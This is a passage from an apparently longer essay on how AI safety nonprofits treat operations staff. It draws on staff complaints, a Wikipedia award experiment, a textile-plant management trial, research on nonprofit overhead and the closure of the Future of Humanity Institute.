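The complaints are equally hard to generalize from. The manager who criticized senior job descriptions also mentioned high burnout among junior staff at some effective altruist organizations, without naming them. In another interview, someone at a six-year-old organization described contacting a chain of former employees to find out how it had made past decisions. This doesn't show that turnover was unusually high.

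The same Rethink Priorities employee described a plausible cause of departures. Organizations often keep hiring other staff until the operations team is overwhelmed, and only then expand it. Someone who joins to support 10 people may be supporting 20 a year later, with the same title and no help.

Operations jobs can also offer little room for promotion. In a nonprofit with one or two operations employees, the next job up may be chief operating officer, which is already filled. A former head of a small AI safety organization argued in a forum comment that hiring staff who don't share the mission means severely limiting their chances of promotion, which creates an awkward relationship. The commenter thought this might be fine for an accountant who is happy to remain one. Anyone who took the job expecting to be promoted would be unpleasantly surprised.

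Operations staff can advance more easily when their organization is growing. Kairos grew from three people to 12 in the first part of 2026 and was setting up its first proper operations team, which creates new positions. A capable associate there might become a manager quickly. At an organization that stays at 15 people, the same associate may have to leave to advance, and it matters a lot to the field whether they move to another safety nonprofit or to a software company.

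There also appear to be no published figures on gender by role in AI safety organizations. It would be useful to know whether women are more common in operations than in research, and whether they leave at different rates. Babcock and colleagues' experiments on thankless tasks can't answer this because they tested who volunteers for such tasks, not who takes a job made up of them. Any organization could count its own staff by gender and role in a few minutes, but the result would mean very little for a team of four.

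### An award for new Wikipedia editors

If people leave because they lack recognition, more recognition should keep some of them. Jana Gallus tested a version of this idea in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), a field experiment on the German-language Wikipedia. Wikipedia relies on volunteers, and many new editors soon stop contributing. Gallus arranged for randomly chosen promising newcomers to receive an award with no money attached, and compared them with similar newcomers who received nothing.

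The award made newcomers about 20% more likely to still be active in the following month, and some of the effect lasted for a year. Recipients were chosen at random, so the difference can't be due to better or keener editors winning more awards. Most of the editors used pseudonyms, so the award is unlikely to have helped their careers. They seem to have stayed because someone had noticed their work, or because they now felt they belonged.

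This makes it plausible that recognition can affect whether operations staff stay, even without a raise or promotion. But the effect can't be the same size. If 85% of a nonprofit's operations staff already stay each year, a 20% increase would bring that to 102%. A small gesture is also less likely to decide whether an employee stays, because quitting means giving up a salary, while editors lose no income when they stop.

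The award also went to newcomers, who had little idea what others thought of them, while an operations manager who has missed three retreats because nobody invited them can already tell fairly well. A certificate might even annoy that manager. An invitation to the next retreat would cost about as much and change something they had complained about.

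## Effects on how well organizations run

Leaving operations managers out of retreats can cause practical problems as well as offend them. If the research team decides at a retreat to hire four people and the operations manager isn't there, nobody may plan for the extra contracts and desks.

Undervaluing operations could make an organization run badly in four ways. Leaders may hire operations staff only after something has failed, or promote good researchers without checking whether they can manage. They may tell operations staff about plans too late for anyone to work out the cost. And when operations staff leave, the organization may lose what they know. All of these also happen for reasons unrelated to status, so a badly run organization is weak evidence that its leaders undervalue operations.

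### Hiring after something fails

A leader who sees operations as an expense will put off hiring for it while things still seem to work. Signs of this delay include researchers paying invoices in the evening and a first operations job that consists mostly of fixing things that have already gone wrong.

In a 2026 forum post for AI safety founders, someone who had spent 12 years setting up operations at young nonprofits in other sectors described the usual first-year mistakes. New organizations don't create a board or settle who can decide what until a funder or a conflict forces them to. They put off the compliance work that lets them legally accept money and employ people. They have no regular way of coordinating, so every question goes through the founder. They also hire for the most visible gap, even though a founder who is a researcher often most needs someone to take over operations.

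The writer was new to AI safety, had no examples from the field and asked for corrections. The post is therefore a reasonable guess about AI safety organizations, and the writer's career gives them a reason to think operations work is important.

Waiting for failure is risky because delays grow slowly and then very fast. Suppose one operations employee can handle 20 requests a week and each colleague makes one request a week. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive and get finished at random intervals, the average time to complete a request, in weeks, is:

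average time = 1 ÷ (requests the employee can handle per week − requests that arrive per week)

With 10 colleagues, a request takes half a working day. With 16, it takes a little over a day, which few people would complain about. With 19, it takes a week, and with 20 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

If an operations employee can handle requests from 20 colleagues and sees every request, they would know at 16 colleagues that only a fifth of their capacity was left. A leader who waits for complaints would find out at about 19. If the organization adds one person a month and takes four months to recruit, the second operations employee would arrive when there are already 23 colleagues. The leader could avoid this by asking the first employee for a forecast, but would have to think the forecast is worth having.

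### Researchers who become managers

In the discussion of the notes by Agarwalla and Amber Dawn, Rowe said that people often become managers because they are good at research. Rowe added that organizations struggle to offer senior jobs outside management, so an ambitious researcher may have no other way to advance. Another commenter thought that managers who shouldn't be managers push people management and financial planning onto operations staff.

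Poor management reflects an undervaluing of operations work if leaders assume that any clever person can manage. They probably wouldn't assume that any clever person can lead an experiment. Signs of poor management include performance reviews that never happen and disputes that drag on because nobody wants to discuss them.

METR has been unusually open about a weakness of this kind, saying in its 2025 advertisement for a director of operations that it "currently has a significant gap" in people management. It wanted someone who could help managers lead their teams, deal with performance problems constructively, and coach managers and other staff who were struggling. METR had already advertised in 2024 for a head of people whose duties included making sure managers had what they needed to be "excellent managers". By December 2026, it listed a budget for management coaching among its staff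 benefits.

Employers don't usually advertise their weaknesses, so the admission is believable. But the advertisement doesn't explain how the gap arose or what harm it did. METR offered the director at least $257,000 and a role as trusted adviser to the chief executive, which doesn't suggest that it undervalued the job. It may have struggled to find good managers, as other organizations in the field do. Governments and AI companies were using METR's research at the time, so the gap evidently didn't stop it from doing influential work, though better management might have led to more of it.

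### A researcher without a visa, a desk or a computing budget

Operations staff at the 2022 meeting complained about last-minute changes, unrealistic timelines, and being excluded from decisions.

In January, the research lead at a nonprofit in Berkeley decides to hire a specialist from abroad for a 14-week experiment. A government agency wants the results by August 31. The specialist accepts the job on March 1 and agrees to start on April 1. The operations manager hears about the hire on March 15, when the research lead asks for a laptop.

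The specialist needs a visa, and the paperwork takes 12 weeks. The nonprofit can apply immediately because, like METR (2026), it is exempt from the annual H-1B lottery. The specialist arrives on June 7 and has to share a desk because the building has none free. It then turns out that the experiment needs $200,000 of computing that is not in the budget. Finding the money and signing a contract with a provider takes another six weeks.

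| | Manager involved from January | Manager told on March 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Visa paperwork starts | March 1 | March 15 |
| Specialist arrives | May 24 | June 7 |
| Computing is ready | May 24 | July 19 |
| Experiment ends | August 30 | October 25 |

The work starts eight weeks late, six of them because of the computing. The specialist can prepare during those six weeks, but at a salary of $350,000 they cost the nonprofit about $40,000 over that time. The missed deadline probably matters more, because the agency may have made its decision by October.

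The April 1 start was never possible, but if the manager had explained this in January, the research lead could have agreed on a later date with the specialist or looked for someone who already had the right to work in the country. Telling operations staff late delays their tasks and also leads people to make promises that a short conversation would have prevented.

One person could have foreseen all of this except perhaps the computing. The Alignment Research Center's *Operations Manager*, an advertisement for a job at METR, lists arranging desks with the manager of a shared building as a duty and experience with this type of H-1B visa as a qualification. It's less clear that the research lead undervalued the operations manager's work, because they may not have known that visas take so long. That would be a much weaker explanation if the same thing happened with the next foreign hire.

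### When the person who knows leaves

Operations staff often know things that nobody has written down, such as why the lease has an odd clause or which bank official can release a payment. The participants in 2022 listed high turnover among junior operations staff, a lack of continuity and nobody to cover absences. They also said they spent too much time on emergencies to build better systems, which would include writing down how things work.

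Turnover does more damage when only one person understands the accounts, even if it is no higher than elsewhere. 80,000 Hours warns that hiring and training replacements can take years. An organization can test how exposed it is by having someone else run payroll while the usual person is on vacation.

### A randomized trial in Indian textile plants

The best causal evidence that management affects performance comes from outside AI safety. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. The firms had 28 plants in total and averaged about 270 employees each. Most of their plants collected plenty of information but did little with it. Among the plants that later received help, 93% recorded quality defects before the trial, but only 29% monitored them daily, and none had a standard way of acting on the results.

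J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes a trial in which consultants spent a month studying plants in both the treatment and control groups and gave all of them recommendations. The consultants then spent four months helping plants at 11 randomly chosen firms introduce 38 standard practices, such as analyzing defects daily and keeping the factory floor tidy. The trial therefore compared advice plus practical help with advice alone.

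The plants that received help adopted an additional 38% of the practices, compared with 12% for the control plants. Output at the plants that received help rose 9.4% relative to the control plants, and their productivity, meaning output relative to all inputs, rose 16.6% within a year. This increased profits by an estimated $325,000 per plant per year. According to Innovation Growth Lab, the help cost $75,000 per plant at a reduced rate, so it would have paid for itself within a year even at three or four times the price.

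Firms had neglected these profitable practices mainly because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would help. Leaders of research nonprofits could make the same mistake without disdaining operations. A founder who has never seen a good budget process won't know what is missing. Plants that received only advice tended to skip the more complex practices, such as defining people's responsibilities. This suggests that telling such a founder to improve the budget may not be enough.

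Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms eight years later, in 2017, for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018). The plants that had received help had lost about 40% of their original improvement, but the control plants had declined too, and the gap between the groups was still about 20 percentage points.

Bloom and colleagues also asked directors and plant managers why practices had stopped. The plants that had received help had dropped 16.7% of all the practices since 2011, and a change of plant manager accounted for 9.9 of those percentage points. In the control firms, a new manager made no significant difference. This would be expected if departing managers take recent improvements with them, because the control firms had fewer to lose. Another common cause was that directors had become too busy.

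Because the trial included only 17 firms, chance could have affected the exact numbers. It also concerned factory operations, which are a textile firm's core work, so the closest equivalent in AI safety is probably managing research projects. The results support the claim that better management can make an organization more productive, but they are not evidence about payroll or office leases.

### Nonprofits that underfund overhead

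Research on nonprofits relates more closely to support work, though the evidence is weaker. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) argues that most nonprofits spend too little on computer systems, financial systems, training and other overhead. Funders expect low overhead, so nonprofits cut it or report less than they spend. The low figures then lead funders to expect even lower overhead, and the organizations gradually lose the ability to do their work well.

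A later article with the same main title, *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle: Does Overhead Spending Really Impact Program Outcomes?*, used data on American arts and cultural nonprofits from 2008 to 2018. It found that program outcomes improved as overhead took a larger share of costs, up to a point, and then got worse. Whether an AI safety nonprofit would gain or lose from spending more on operations would therefore depend on how large a share of its costs already goes to overhead.

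The study was observational, so high overhead may not have caused all of the decline on the falling side of the curve. Suppose a theater spends $200,000 on overhead and $800,000 on programs, so overhead is 20% of its costs. If it loses a major donor and cuts program spending to $300,000, overhead rises to 40% without any new spending on administration. The theater would then have high overhead and poor results, but the lost donation would have caused both.

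Managers may also underreport overhead, since they have a reason to make it look small. In *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa used an experiment designed to reveal such underreporting. They note that people still prefer low overhead, even though little evidence suggests that a financially responsible nonprofit must keep it low.

Charities can count some operations work as program spending, so overhead is also not the same as operations. If Rowe is right that donors put less pressure on effective altruist organizations to keep overhead down, an AI safety nonprofit can't blame weak systems entirely on its funders.

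### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute did influential early work on AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and it had about 40 staff at its peak. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, tells its history from the point of view of a researcher who worked there for most of that time.

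FHI's main problem in its last years was administrative. In 2018 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, but much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and later froze it. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. From 2020 the faculty also stopped FHI from raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

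FHI lost research as well as staff because of this. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that a researcher who had led COVID-19 forecasts wanted to extend them to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but accepting it proved too difficult for the university, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers.

Sandberg admits that FHI shared the blame. It invested too little in its relationship with the faculty, misjudged several times how people elsewhere in the university would take its messages, and managed its growth poorly. Some of the friction was over small things, such as a guest's SIM card that FHI bought and forgot to cancel, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In a letter quoted by Ough, he wrote that Bostrom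 delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

FHI's leaders clearly admired their operations staff, which is evidence against the view that FHI undervalued operations. Bostrom praised their "heroic efforts". Sandberg recalls that most of the really successful staff joined research discussions and helped write papers, so they had some of the inclusion that the 2022 participants wanted.

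They did not have manageable jobs. Tanya Singh, who had given the talk on force multiplication, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. Sandberg's report praised such efforts, and two former employees responded to that praise after Pablo (2024) posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum. Carrick Flynn, who had sent and received the 308 emails, wrote that the work had terrible consequences for some people's health and families. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI in its earlier years, remembered leaders praising people for extreme hours instead of fixing "a clearly dysfunctional situation". When Singh left in 2022, the faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

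FHI's operations staff seem to have been well respected but given too little help. Admiration for them may even have hidden the problem, because a leader has less reason to fix a system when someone keeps it running by working all night.

Former staff disagree about why FHI closed. Flynn wrote that Oxford killed it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom's poor management of the relationship with Oxford was probably the largest single cause. The university told Bostrom it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. It had investigated him in 2023, after a racist email he wrote in 1996 became public. It concluded that he did not hold racist views and said the email had nothing to do with the closure.

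Two other organizations offer a rough comparison. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, survived under the same faculty's rules, though its work looked more like ordinary academic research. FHI's largest team left the university in 2021 to escape the rules and did well as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Both the rules and FHI's handling of them seem to have mattered, so it isn't clear from FHI's history that better operations would have saved it.

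### The 2015 Puerto Rico conference

FHI's staff also took part in what may be the field's best example of successful operations work, a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held the conference. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI told 80,000 Hours that organizing it took tremendous effort, most of which required operational skills. He credited the event with getting work on AI safety and strategy moving, and judged it "probably more important than any single piece of research" of recent years.

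Sandberg also calls the conference influential. But Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, so interest in the risks of AI was already growing, and researchers had written the arguments that people came to discuss. Snyder-Beattie's comparison is an informed guess, and nobody can check how the field would have developed without the event.

It's also unclear which part of the organizing mattered most. A failed venue or a lost visa could have ruined the conference, as in the O-ring model, but many organizers would have been competent enough to prevent that. Choosing the right people and getting them to come was probably much harder. The conference is therefore better evidence for the value of soft ops than of logistics, though both were necessary.

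### Other reasons organizations run badly

Some poor execution results from an organization's small size rather than from undervaluing operations. In the earlier example, an operations hire was worth more than another researcher only in an organization with at least nine researchers. A nonprofit whose four researchers book their own flights may have chosen sensibly, and 80,000 Hours notes that small organizations can often get by with few systems.

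Fast growth can overload even well-respected staff. The queue in the example grew because requests increased faster than the nonprofit could recruit, and it would have grown just as fast under a highly respected operations manager. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that low status itself slows growth. When he wrote, applications from prospective MATS fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. A shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others would also produce this gap.

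Inexperience is harder to separate from undervaluation. *Here are the most common mistakes I see when I'm providing coaching*, by a coach who works with AI safety founders, advises them to read business books despite the irritating buzzwords, because the books explain how to get things done. A founder who has never heard of cash-flow planning is inexperienced, but one who refuses to read about it because business books seem vapid has a low opinion of the subject and stays inexperienced as a result. Other founders learn quickly. *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things* lists getting help with legal work among its lessons.

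Host institutions can also prevent leaders from paying operations staff more, even when those leaders value the work highly. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then at a similar center in Cambridge, told 80,000 Hours that a university project manager needs roughly the same skills as one in business, but that fixed academic salaries make it hard to hire people of the right caliber.

These explanations differ in when the problems should end. Problems caused by growth should ease when growth slows, those caused by a founder's inexperience should fade after a few years, and those caused by university rules should end when the organization leaves its university. Undervaluation becomes more plausible when a stable, independent organization with experienced leaders keeps making the same mistakes, especially if it plans its research carefully. An organization that can account for every hour of computing but loses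 track of when its lease ends is unlikely to lack planning skill.
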